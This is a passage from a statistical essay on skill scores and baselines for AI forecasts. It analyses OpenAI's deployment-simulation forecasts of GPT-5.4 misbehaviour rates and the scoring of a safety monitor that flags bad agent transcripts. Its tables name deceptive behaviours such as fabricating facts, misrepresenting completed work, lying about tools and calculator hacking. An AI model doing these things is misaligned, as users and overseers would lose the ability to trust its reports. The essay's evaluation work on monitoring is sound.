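where E_f and E_p are the Brier scores of the forecaster and the price, and C is the average product of their errors. A small weight on the forecaster improves on the price whenever C is less than E_p. For example, if E_f is 0.10, E_p is 0.08 and C is 0.07, the forecaster has a skill score of −0.25 against the price. But a weight of 0.25 gives a combined score of 0.0775, about 3% better than the price alone. If the forecaster just copies the price and adds random errors, C equals E_p on average and no weight helps. Dominus's count doesn't test for this kind of contribution, and an evaluator who wanted to would have to choose the weight using earlier questions.

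### Zero for saying nothing

*FutureSim*, which also tests AI agents on world events, sets its zero point much lower. Its 330 questions have no fixed list of answers. An agent might have to name Nepal's next prime minister, for example, so there is no obvious base rate to use. The agent can give up to five possible answers with probabilities, and its score on each question is

1 − sum of (probability − outcome)²

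where the outcome is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and the sum includes the correct answer even if the agent didn't name it. Abstaining scores 0, and putting 100% on a wrong answer scores −1.

If an agent's probabilities are calibrated, its expected score is the sum of their squares, which can't be negative. For example, an agent that always names one answer, gives it 25%, and is right a quarter of the time has an expected score of 0.25² ≈ 0.06. A negative average therefore shows overconfidence, not just ignorance. The open-weight models had negative scores when they used the software their developers recommend. The best agent, GPT 5.5, had a positive score but was also overconfident. It gave the wrong answer at least a 50% probability in 27% of its wrong final predictions.

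A forecaster can get a positive score on FutureSim with very little knowledge. In a two-candidate election, giving each candidate 50% always scores 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. The same forecast would have a Brier skill score of zero against a base rate of 50%. A FutureSim score of 0.5 could therefore come from 50% guesses on easy questions or from real insight on open-ended ones, and comparing it with a ForecastBench score would be meaningless.

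### Keeping the mean as a first hurdle

The mean is still worth reporting because it is easy to calculate and available for any set of outcomes. Most tasks have no market price, and a new kind of task has no last value. Even when a study reports only a Brier score and a success rate, a reader can work out the skill score. The mean also leaves researchers few choices, mainly whether to take it from the training or the test data. With other baselines, someone who defines the groups or picks the reference after seeing the results can make a predictor look better or worse.

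A predictor that scores below zero against the mean is also worse than any reference that scores above zero on the same cases. An evaluator can therefore reject the predictor in its current form without collecting prices or building a more complicated baseline.

A common baseline also makes it easier to compare studies. Weather forecasters often measure skill against a 30-year average, according to the Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation*. Suppose one AI study reports a skill score of 0.10 against a market price and another reports 0.40 against the last value. If the price scores 0.66 against the mean and the last value scores 0.20, the first predictor scores 0.69 against the mean and the second scores 0.52, so the first does better despite its lower reported score. The comparison is still imperfect because some outcomes are easier to predict than others, but readers can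 make it only if each study also reports its reference's score against the mean.

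## What goes wrong when outcomes are heavy-tailed?

Outcomes are heavy-tailed when a few cases make up most of the total or the variance. The cost of AI incidents, the computing time agents use and the number of downloads a model gets could all be heavy-tailed. A better baseline doesn't help when one outcome is so large that it determines both the predictor's error and the baseline's.

Suppose an AI company has 100 incidents with its agents, of which 99 cost $1 each and one costs $1,000. The mean is $10.99 and the variance is 9,880. Predictor A forecasts $10 for each small incident and $900 for the large one. It is wrong by a factor of ten in 99 cases, but its mean squared error is only 180 and its skill score is 0.98. Predictor B is exactly right about the small incidents but forecasts $100 for the large one. Its mean squared error is 8,100 and its skill score is 0.18.

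To see why, write the skill score as a weighted average over the cases:

skill score = sum of wᵢ × (1 − eᵢ²/dᵢ²), where wᵢ = dᵢ² / (sum of all d²)

Here eᵢ is the predictor's error on case i and dᵢ is the distance of that outcome from the mean. Each case's weight is its share of the baseline's squared error. The large incident has a weight of 0.99 and the other 99 cases share the remaining 0.01, so both scores depend almost entirely on the forecast for that incident.

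Recalibration doesn't distinguish the two predictors either. Each makes only two different forecasts, so a straight line can convert either set into the correct costs. The squared correlation is therefore 1 for both. But the single large incident determines the slope of that line.

Recording one outcome wrongly can also reverse the result. *On the importance of observation uncertainty when evaluating and comparing models* (2023), a hydrology paper, warns that a few outliers can disproportionately affect a skill score, and that comparisons between models may be invalid if they ignore errors in the observations. If someone had typed an extra zero and the large incident really cost $100, B's skill score would be 1 and A's would be −66.

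### When the variance never settles

A new sample would contain different large incidents, or none. If, in the long run, 1% of incidents cost $1,000 and the rest all cost the same small amount, about 37% of samples of 100 incidents will contain only small ones. The variance in those samples is zero, so the skill score is undefined.

The problem is worse when large cases have no typical size. In the simplest power law, the probability that an outcome exceeds x is x^(−α) for any x above 1, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The variance is finite only if α is above 2. With α = 1.5, the mean is 3 but the variance is infinite. Any actual sample has a finite variance, but it typically grows with the cube root of the sample size, so a thousand times as many cases makes it about ten times larger. This sample variance is the denominator of the skill score, so the denominator doesn't converge as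 cases are added.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, argues that R² can then look high in a sample even though its true value is zero. He considers an outcome of the form

outcome = aX + b + ε

where X is the input, with a standard normal distribution, and ε is a power-law error that averages zero. In a large sample,

R² ≈ a² / (a² + average of ε²)

Taleb starts with errors of finite variance and then lets the variance grow without limit, which takes R² to zero. But the average squared error in a sample is always finite, so the sample R² is always above zero. In one of his examples, the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The sample R² is 0.985, although the true R² is zero.

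Held-out data wouldn't prevent this. The same formula gives the skill score of a predictor that is given a and b in advance, and a test sample can lack extreme errors as easily as a training sample.

The result depends on which part of the outcome has the heavy tail. Taleb assumes a thin-tailed input and heavy-tailed errors. If task lengths were heavy-tailed, and the cost of running an agent were proportional to task length apart from thin-tailed errors, R² would tend towards 1 instead. If both parts had equally heavy tails, R² would keep changing depending on which part happened to contain the largest value. Similarly, Taleb finds that when two variables are heavy-tailed, one case that is extreme on both can push their correlation close to 1 or −1, regardless of the other cases.

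Many AI outcomes are bounded, so their variance can't be infinite. A yes-or-no result or a benchmark score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so Taleb's argument doesn't affect the results for assessors and benchmark predictors. Costs and computing time usually have a limit too, such as an agent's budget, but a limit helps little if samples rarely come near it.

For example, if the power law with α = 1.5 is capped at one million, its true variance is finite, at about 4,000, but more than 90% of that variance comes from values above 10,000, which occur once in a million cases. A sample of 1,000 typically has a variance of about 50. If a predictor perfectly forecast a separate part of the outcome that also had a variance of 50, it would usually seem to explain about half of the total variance in the sample, when it really explained about 1%. Taleb's argument therefore still matters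 for bounded data if the bound is far above anything in the sample.

It is harder to tell how much heavy tails matter in a given data set. Taleb applies the argument to studies that predict income from IQ. In one data set, the squared errors averaged 1.24 billion, but he got 2.2 billion when he estimated the average from the shape of the tail. He concludes that the true R² is virtually zero. That correction alone doesn't show this, because it would only reduce an R² of 0.10 to about 0.06.

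### Why resampling doesn't reveal the problem

The bootstrap would make predictor B's score look reliable. About 37% of resamples leave out the large incident and give no score. In nearly all the others, B's skill score is between 0.15 and 0.18, so an evaluator who ignored the failed resamples would report a very narrow interval.

This interval is misleading because every copy of the large incident has the same forecast. The skill score would have been 1 if B had forecast $1,000 for that incident, and −0.01 if B had forecast $1. The 99 small incidents give no information about how B would do on the next large one. A resample also can't contain a $5,000 incident, because the original sample doesn't.

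Confidence intervals for a skill score can fail even when the variance is finite. They usually rely on the average squared error being roughly normally distributed, which requires the squared errors to have finite variance. If the errors have a power-law tail, this means α has to be above 4. When α is between 2 and 4, the predictor has a true skill score, but the usual intervals around an estimate of it can't be trusted.

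### What hydrologists found in river flows

Hydrologists have studied this problem more than most, because a river can carry much of its water in a few floods. Their standard measure, the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, is the skill score against the mean flow. In *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling*, Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021) measured the score's sampling uncertainty across a large set of river basins. The uncertainty was substantial because the squared errors have heavy tails, so a few days can strongly influence a score based on years of data. They argue that ignoring this uncertainty has made the conclusions of many modelling studies unreliable.

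In *Improved Estimators of Model Performance Efficiency for Skewed Hydrologic Data*, Lamontagne, Barber and Vogel (2020) used simulations for 447 river basins so that they could compare sample estimates of efficiency with the true value. The ordinary score was generally right on average but varied enormously from sample to sample. The score calculated from the logarithms of the flows hardly varied, but it greatly overestimated the efficiency for the flows themselves, so a score's stability across samples doesn't show that it accurately estimates the intended quantity.

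Their alternative assumes that observed and predicted flows follow lognormal distributions, whose logarithms are normal, with different parameters for each month. Towler (2020), in *LBEms function*, gives code based on theirs. If the logarithms have mean m and variance s², the flows have

mean = exp(m + s²/2)

variance = exp(2m + s²) × (exp(s²) − 1)

The code puts these values into the formula Murphy used to break a skill score into correlation, spread and bias. This helps because every day contributes to the estimates of m and s², whereas a few floods dominate the variance of the raw flows. In the simulations, the new estimators were considerably better than the ordinary score.

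The formula assumes a lognormal tail, so it will underestimate the variance if the real tail is heavier. It is also sensitive to small errors in s. With m = 0, the variance is about 2,900 when s = 2 but about 6,700 when s = 2.1, and an error of 0.1 would be typical with 200 independent cases. Some of the error in the variance cancels in the skill score, which depends on ratios, but an evaluator with a few dozen AI incidents couldn't expect a precise answer. Rivers, unlike AI incidents, also have decades of daily records that can be used to check whether the lognormal assumption is reasonable.

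A comparison can be clear even when the scores are uncertain. Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Technical note*, compared a national model of US rivers with 17 simple benchmarks in about 4,900 basins. They mainly used the Kling-Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, spread and bias, and resampled whole years 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in the scores. In most basins the model was clearly better or clearly worse than the benchmarks, but many cases were unclear. The evaluation covered up to 38 years, so most records would have included several floods. The resampling can't account for floods larger than any on record.

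### Other ways to score the same forecasts

An evaluator can reduce the influence of large cases by changing the measure of error, but this also changes which forecasts score best. The table shows the scores of predictors A and B on five measures, where y is the outcome and z is the forecast. The baseline for each measure is the constant forecast that scores best on it.

| Measure of error | Forecast it rewards | A's skill score | B's skill score |
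|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Absolute error | Median | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Squared error of the logarithms | Geometric mean | −10.1 | 0.89 |
| y ln(y/z) − y + z | Mean | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| y/z − ln(y/z) − 1 | Mean | 0.40 | 0.97 |

**Logarithms.** With logarithms, a forecast that is ten times too high costs the same whether the outcome is $1 or $1,000. A makes that mistake 99 times and B makes the opposite mistake once. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, work out what such measures reward. If the error is (g(z) − g(y))² for some reversible function g, the best forecast is

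g⁻¹(average of g(y))

Squared error on logarithms rewards forecasting the geometric mean, which equals the median when the outcomes are lognormal. In the simulation, the logarithms of the outcomes had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Squared error on the outcomes themselves rewards a forecast of 2.05, the mean, while using square roots rewards 1.43 and using logarithms would reward 1. Adding up 1,000 forecasts of 1 gives a total of 1,000, but the expected total is about 2,050. Multiplying each forecast by exp(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithms, corrects this only if the lognormal assumption is right. Taleb similarly argues that a transformation solves the problem only if it is exactly the right one.

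An evaluator who takes logarithms must also change the baseline to the geometric mean, which is about $1.07 in the example with 100 incidents. If the evaluator kept the ordinary mean of $10.99, A's skill score would rise from −10.1 to 0.11, and very poor forecasts would seem informative.

Outcomes of zero cause another difficulty because zero has no logarithm. Evaluators often add a constant before taking logs, but then the best forecast depends on the constant. If half of all incidents cost nothing and half cost $99, the mean cost is $49.50, but the best forecast under this scoring is $9 if evaluators add $1 and about $1 if they add one cent.

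Hydrologists sometimes want the change in emphasis. Santos (2018) notes that they often use logarithms to focus on low flows, which makes sense when planning for drought but not for floods.

**Absolute error.** The median minimizes expected absolute error, even if the evaluator measures the error on logarithms or another increasing function of the outcomes. The median incident costs $1, so the baseline is $1. If the baseline were the mean, a constant prediction of $1 would have a skill score of 0.49 despite using no information about individual incidents.

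In this example, one case still dominates under absolute error. A baseline of $1 is exactly right for the small incidents, so all of its error comes from the large one. B gets a skill score of 0.10 by forecasting $100 for that incident instead of $1. A forecasts the large incident far better, but its forecasts for the 99 small incidents are each $9 too high, which cancels almost all of that gain.

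**Trimming.** Some evaluators drop the largest outcomes before calculating a score. Without the most expensive incident, B would be perfect and A would be wrong every time. But that incident accounts for 91% of the total cost, so evaluators could learn very little from the remaining data about what the company has to pay. The 99 remaining outcomes are also identical, which makes the skill score undefined.

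Capping large outcomes instead of dropping them can make a predictor look better. Taleb notes that the incomes in his IQ example had a cap, and argues that this creates an illusion of a high R². In the earlier power-law example, lowering the cap from one million to 100 raises the share of the total variance that comes from the separate part, which has a variance of 50, from 1% to about 63%, even though the predictor hasn't changed.

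**Averaging over groups.** Averaging the skill scores of separate groups, such as rivers or companies, keeps one group from dominating. But Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that it also changes which forecast scores best, because it gives less weight to groups with a larger spread. Suppose each group has two outcomes, where the first is always 0 and the second is equally likely to be 2 or 20. The second outcome averages 11, but the forecast of it with the best expected average score is about 2.2, because groups with an outcome of 20 get a hundredth of the weight of the others.

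An evaluator can keep the ordinary skill score and recalculate it with each case left out in turn. Suppose five incidents cause losses of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 80, and the forecasts are 8, 6, 4, 2 and 60. The skill score is 0.89, and it barely changes if any one of the four small incidents is left out. Without the large one it is −3, because the predictor ranks the small incidents in reverse order. The same kind of reversal occurs in OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates.

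This method finds the problem, but it can't show whether the predictor would identify the next large incident or was lucky with this one. Statisticians also use the variation between these recalculated scores to estimate a jackknife standard error. *bootjack function* (Clark and Shook, 2023) describes software that reports it beside the bootstrap standard error. Neither estimate can account for large cases missing from the sample.

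Tyralis and Papacharalampous argue that evaluators should choose the target and the error measure in advance. They trained the same kind of model with three different error measures to predict Melbourne house prices from floor area. On 4,399 houses not used in training, each version did best on the measure it was trained with. They therefore consider it inconsistent to judge one model by several competing measures. This is a good rule for choosing the best model, but comparing measures can still show whether a result depends on a single case.

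### Should the largest cases dominate?

There is a good argument that the ordinary skill score treats A and B correctly. A company's budget has to cover the total cost, so the company cares mainly about the $1,000 incident. A's forecasts add up to $1,890, enough to cover the actual total of $1,099, while B's add up to only $199. Squared error also rewards forecasting the mean, and the means of many incidents add up to the expected total, which isn't true of medians. On this view, the mistake is to draw a general conclusion from a sample with only one large incident.

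The argument gives a good reason to target the mean, but not necessarily to use squared error, which gives the large incident 99% of the weight when it accounts for 91% of the cost. The last two rows of the table show other measures that also reward forecasting the mean. The large incident makes up 82% of the baseline's error under the first and 37% under the second. A does better under one and B under the other, so choosing the mean as the target doesn't determine which predictor is better. The evaluator also has to decide whether being $100 too low on a $1,000 incident is as bad as being $100 too low on a $110 one. For a fixed budget it is, which favours squared error over measures based on ratios.

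Giving large cases most of the weight doesn't guarantee good forecasts of them either. *On the choice of calibration metrics for high flow estimation* compared ways of tuning river models in 492 US basins. Estimates of each year's highest flow were more than 20% worse from models tuned to the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency than from models tuned to annual peaks, mainly because the Nash-Sutcliffe models underestimated how much the flow varies. This fits the earlier result that forecasts with the lowest squared error vary less than the outcomes. But the models tuned to annual peaks did poorly on other measures of high flow.

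The best remedy is a larger sample, if one is available. If one incident in 100 is large, an evaluator needs about 3,000 incidents to see 30 large ones. When outcomes follow a power law, the required sample can be impossible to collect. Halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many cases when the variance is finite, eight times as many when α is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many when α is 1.1. An evaluator with only one large incident can still report each predictor's forecast for it and summarize the errors on the small incidents separately, which for A and B would be more informative than either 0.98 or 0.18.

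## Did OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates add information?

In March 2026, OpenAI forecast how often its language model GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares a revised set of these forecasts with the actual rates. The revised forecasts explain about 74% of the variance across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but using the previous model's rates as the forecast explains about 86%.

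### How deployment simulation works

The method, called deployment simulation, has four steps:

1. Take real conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have another language model, the grader, check the reply for each kind of misbehaviour.
4. Use the share of replies that the grader flags as the forecast.

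After the release, the same grader checks real replies from the new model. For GPT-5.4, the openings came from about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, the previous model in the series. The actual rates came from about 700,000 conversations between 12 and 26 March.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment, extremism and encouraging users to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine are mostly forms of deception. In "fabricated facts", for example, the model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. In "calculator hacking", it uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

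Williams and colleagues used two baselines. The first is a last-value baseline, which repeats GPT-5.2's rate in each category. The second uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For each of nine disallowed-content categories, they fitted a straight line, on logarithmic scales, between three earlier models' failure rates on these prompts and their rates in ChatGPT, and used it to estimate GPT-5.4's rate.

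Williams and colleagues mostly measure multiplicative error, the larger of two rates divided by the smaller, because they care less about absolute errors than about forecasts that are several times too high or too low. They found this measure hard to use in a statistical test, so their main tests use the log score, which they call binomial negative log-likelihood. The score treats each reply as a separate yes-or-no event, which matches how the counts arise. Both measures can be infinite when a count is zero, so the team converted K flagged replies out of N to a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1).

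### The registered tests

Before seeing the outcomes, the team registered predictions that the simulation would have a better average log score than the previous rates and a better one than the Challenging Prompts estimates. They used a sign-flip test, which assumes that if two methods are equally good, each category's difference in log score was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The p-value is the share of all possible sign combinations that favour the simulation at least as much as the observed combination.

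The team improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found that a programming error had made the Challenging Prompts baseline too weak, and that GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts had been miscopied as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The June version of the paper by Williams and colleagues gives the results at each stage.

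| Stage | Categories where simulation beat the previous rate | p | Categories where it beat Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The corrected results don't support the first prediction, because the simulation's average log score was slightly worse than the previous rate's. The results favour the second, but Williams and colleagues say this finding isn't confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

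OpenAI also registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. Its audit found none, but this conclusion assumes the audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times.

### Skill scores from the published rates

Williams and colleagues' main evidence that their forecasts are accurate is a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and actual rates. It covers 60 forecasts, each for one category in one release: 20 for GPT-5.4 and 40 retrospective ones for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The paper doesn't report skill scores, so those in the rest of this section are calculated from the rounded rates in its GPT-5.4 table. Eight of the 20 categories show the main patterns.

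| Category | Actual rate per 100,000 replies | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 259.1 | 281.2 | 256.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
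| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Across all 20 categories, the actual rates have a variance of 9,635. The simulation has a mean squared error of 2,520, so its skill score against the mean is 0.74. The previous rates have a mean squared error of 1,313 and a skill score of 0.86. The simulation's skill against the previous rates is 1 − 2,520/1,313 = −0.92, because its mean squared error is almost twice theirs.

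The next table repeats the calculation with logarithms and with the log score. Even a perfect forecast of the rate has a log score above zero, so the skill score uses the amount by which each forecast's log score exceeds a perfect forecast's. The companion study *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) calls this excess "regret". For rare events, it is almost exactly y ln(y/z) − y + z, where y is the actual rate and z is the forecast. The previous section applied this measure to the cost of incidents.

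| Measure | Simulation against the mean | Previous rate against the mean | Simulation against the previous rate | The same, without one category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.74 | 0.86 | −0.92 | +0.47 without fabricated facts |
| Squared error of logarithms | 0.65 | 0.73 | −0.30 | +0.42 without calculator hacking |
| Log score | 0.79 | 0.84 | −0.37 | +0.21 without fabricated facts |

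The mean across categories is an easy baseline to beat because rates differ so much between categories. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of 100,000 replies but mentioned being in an evaluation in only two. The previous model's rates already show most of this pattern. A high correlation is easy to get for the same reason. Across the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation between the logarithms of forecast and actual rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when the previous model's rates serve as the forecast.

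Comparing the Challenging Prompts estimates with the mean also makes them look better than they should. They explain 60% of the variance across their nine categories, even though they put extremism at 0.1 when the actual rate was 4.6, and non-violent wrongdoing at 0.7 when the actual rate was 11.4. The previous rates explain 89% of the same variance. The simulation has a skill score of 0.68 against the Challenging Prompts estimates but −0.17 against the previous rates, so the baseline it beat in the second registered test was a weak one.

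### One category decides the sign

Fabricated facts account for about three quarters of the simulation's squared error. Without that category, the simulation's skill score against the previous rates rises from −0.92 to +0.47. But dropping only that category favours the simulation, because the previous rates also had one very large error. GPT-5.4 lied about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and this category accounts for about three quarters of the previous rates' squared error. Dropping it alone gives the simulation a score of −7.2. Dropping both categories gives −2.9, and dropping concealed uncertainty as well gives −0.2.

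On a log scale, calculator hacking makes up 61% of the simulation's error, because its forecast was too low by a factor of 21, compared with 2.5 for fabricated facts. Removing calculator hacking raises the score from −0.30 to +0.42, while removing fabricated facts raises it only to −0.23. On the original scale, removing calculator hacking makes almost no difference.

The log score falls between the two and gives common misbehaviour more weight than the team's stated priorities suggest. It penalises a 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts more than a 21-fold error on calculator hacking, because the grader flags fabricated facts nine times as often. A team that cares mainly about multiplicative errors might have preferred to test the difference in squared logarithms.

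The copying error shows how much the result depends on one number. If GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts had been 74, the simulation's skill score would have been +0.41 instead of −0.92. This number is also why the average log score changed sign between the April forecasts and the corrected results.

### Categories where the rate changed

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) argues that the categories whose rates change a lot matter most. The simulation had the smaller multiplicative error in eight of the 11 categories where GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

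This comparison favours the simulation. The baseline is the previous rate, so its error is the change in the rate, and choosing the categories that changed most means choosing the ones where the baseline did worst. The selection also uses information that OpenAI didn't have before the release. A developer can, however, see in advance whether the simulation predicts a large change. According to the published rates, the simulation's forecast differed from GPT-5.2's rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and it was more accurate than the baseline in four of them.

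The evidence on the direction of change is better. Over three releases, the disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. The rate rose in eight of the 13, so always predicting a rise would have beaten Challenging Prompts. Against that baseline, the simulation's skill score for accuracy is (12 − 8)/(13 − 8) = 0.8. This is weaker evidence than 13 independent predictions would be, because the tests on two of the three releases were retrospective and the same categories recur.

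These direction forecasts compare a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. The forecasts that OpenAI published before the release did much worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists a simulated rate for GPT-5.4 beside a rate for GPT-5.2 in 11 disallowed-content categories. Comparing the two rates gives the right direction in four of the 11 categories. Eight rates were implied to fall, but six of them rose. Some of the changes were small, and the card's GPT-5.2 rates differ from those in the later study, so the measurements may not be fully comparable.

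### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues separated the error caused by differences between the simulation and the real product from the error caused by changes in what users ask. To measure the first, they had GPT-5.4 write new replies to openings from its own conversations. Apart from sampling error, any gap between the misbehaviour rate in these replies and the actual rate must come from differences between the simulation and the product. To measure the second, they compared the rate in these replies with the rate in GPT-5.4's replies to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations.

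The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the mismatch arose mainly because it generated the simulated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed the problem.

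Their explanation is plausible for calculator hacking, which depends on a browser tool. Chance can't explain the error, because a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is about three replies in 200,000, and the actual rate would have produced about 70.

If this kind of error persists between models, a developer can correct for it before release by multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to GPT-5.2's simulated rate. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for the new model, and GPT-5.2's real rate was 17.8, so the corrected forecast is 17.8 × 25.1/14.3 = 31.2. This is closer to the actual rate of 39.0 than the original forecast of 25.1.

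The paper gives the necessary rates for nine disallowed-content categories. The correction raises the simulation's skill against the previous rate from −0.17 to +0.08 on the original scale, and from 0.37 to 0.47 on a log scale. The test is small and retrospective, and it leaves out all the deception categories, where the two largest failures occurred.

OpenAI has since adopted a similar comparison. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts changes in misbehaviour rates by comparing simulations of the new and old models. It also reports that simulated and actual rates for GPT-5.5 differed by a median factor of 1.2. This shows that the simulation has become more faithful, but doesn't show that it forecasts a new model's rates any better. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much since it made them.

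The measurements can be wrong as well as the forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing personal information from conversations may cause the grader to flag fabricated facts where there are none, and that this may affect GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differently. It doesn't say whether the problem affected the GPT-5.4 study, but the fabricated-facts category determines the sign of two of the three skill scores.

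### What 20 categories can't settle

The simulation may contain new information even though it didn't beat the previous rates. Averaging the two forecasts in each category gives a squared error 1% lower than using the previous rates alone. Averaging their logarithms lowers the error on the log scale by 6%. These gains are too small to be convincing, but they are what one would expect if the simulation contained information that the previous rates didn't.

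Sheahan and Carroll simulated five OpenAI models using openings from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They ranked the models within each category by simulated and by actual misbehaviour rate, so the result doesn't depend on differences between categories. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.57 over 18 categories, so even old public conversations can help identify which models misbehave more. They didn't compare this with a ranking based on each model's predecessor.

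With only 20 categories, the data don't rule out a large advantage for either forecast. A t-interval for the difference in mean squared error (simulation minus previous rates) runs from about −3,200 to 5,600. The lower end is impossible because the previous rates' mean squared error is only 1,313, and no forecast could reduce it by more than that. The interval is unreliable because a few large differences dominate it.

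The categories also aren't independent tests, because they share one model, one grader and one simulation. An error in the simulated browser, for instance, could affect several kinds of deception. The study has only three releases to resample for a claim about future models.

The previous release's rate could also be a stronger baseline if it came from more recent data. GPT-5.2's rates came from conversations in December and January, at least five weeks before the GPT-5.4 measurements began. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one release than between successive releases. However, Williams and colleagues expect more recent openings to improve the simulation too.

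All three measures ignore severity. A missed rise in sexual content involving minors, which occurred in 12 of 100,000 replies, adds far less to the squared error than an equally large proportional mistake about concealed uncertainty, which was more common. The most serious misbehaviour might not be scored at all, since OpenAI says its simulations can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

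## What does the score say about a monitor for rare events?

OpenAI's simulation only had to predict how common each kind of misbehaviour would be, whereas a safety monitor has to find the individual transcripts (logs of an AI system's work) in which it happened. When few transcripts contain misbehaviour, even a useful monitor can have a skill score close to zero.

Suppose a company's AI agents produce a million transcripts, of which 1,000 contain misbehaviour. A monitor flags 10,000 transcripts, including 900 of the bad ones.

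| | Bad | Benign | Total | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,900 | 990,000 | 0.0101% |
| All | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Someone who reads the flagged 1% of transcripts will find 90% of the misbehaviour. A random 1% would contain about ten bad transcripts.

### One monitor, several scores

Suppose the monitor is calibrated, so it states 0.09 for every flagged transcript and 0.000101 for every other one. If n transcripts all get the probability q and a share q of them are bad, their squared errors add up to nq(1 − q):

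flagged: 10,000 × 0.09 × 0.91 = 819

not flagged: 990,000 × 0.000101 × 0.9999 = 100

base rate for every transcript: 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 999

The Brier skill score is 1 − 919/999 = 0.08.

For the log score, the total for each group is n times −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q):

flagged: 10,000 × 0.3025 = 3,025

not flagged: 990,000 × 0.00103 = 1,020

base rate for every transcript: 1,000,000 × 0.007907 = 7,907

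The skill for the log score is 1 − 4,045/7,907 = 0.49.

The two results differ because the Brier score depends on differences between probabilities, while the log score depends on their ratios. On the 900 transcripts it catches, the monitor raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.09. That is still far from 1, so the squared error on each transcript falls only from 0.998 to 0.83. But 0.09 is 90 times the base rate, so the log score improves by ln 90 = 4.5 on each transcript.

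For a calibrated monitor that sorts transcripts into just two groups, there is a shortcut:

Brier skill score = (recall − false-alarm rate) × (precision − share bad among the rest)

Recall is the share of bad transcripts that the monitor flags, which is 0.9 here. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign transcripts that it flags, 9,100/999,000 = 0.0091. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are bad, 0.09. The formula gives (0.9 − 0.0091) × (0.09 − 0.0001) = 0.08. When bad transcripts and false alarms are both rare, the score is roughly recall times precision, so low precision keeps the score low. Catching all 1,000 bad transcripts with the same number of false alarms would raise the score only to 0.10.

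If the monitor flags the same transcripts but assigns each a probability of 50%, its squared error on them is 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500, and the total is 2,600. The Brier skill score falls to 1 − 2,600/999 = −1.6.

| Probability for flagged transcripts | Probability for the rest | Brier skill | Log-score skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | −1.6 | −0.01 | 0.95 |
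| 1 | 0 | −8.2 | minus infinity | 0.95 |

The ranking is the same in every row, so AUROC doesn't change. The last row describes a yes-or-no monitor whose answers an evaluator treats as probabilities of 1 and 0. A company that sends every flagged transcript to a reviewer would get the same results from all three.

### When the test set has more misbehaviour

Evaluators often collect or construct extra bad transcripts because a random sample would contain few. Suppose a test set has 1,000 bad transcripts and 1,000 benign ones, and the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. It would flag 900 of the bad transcripts and about nine of the benign ones.

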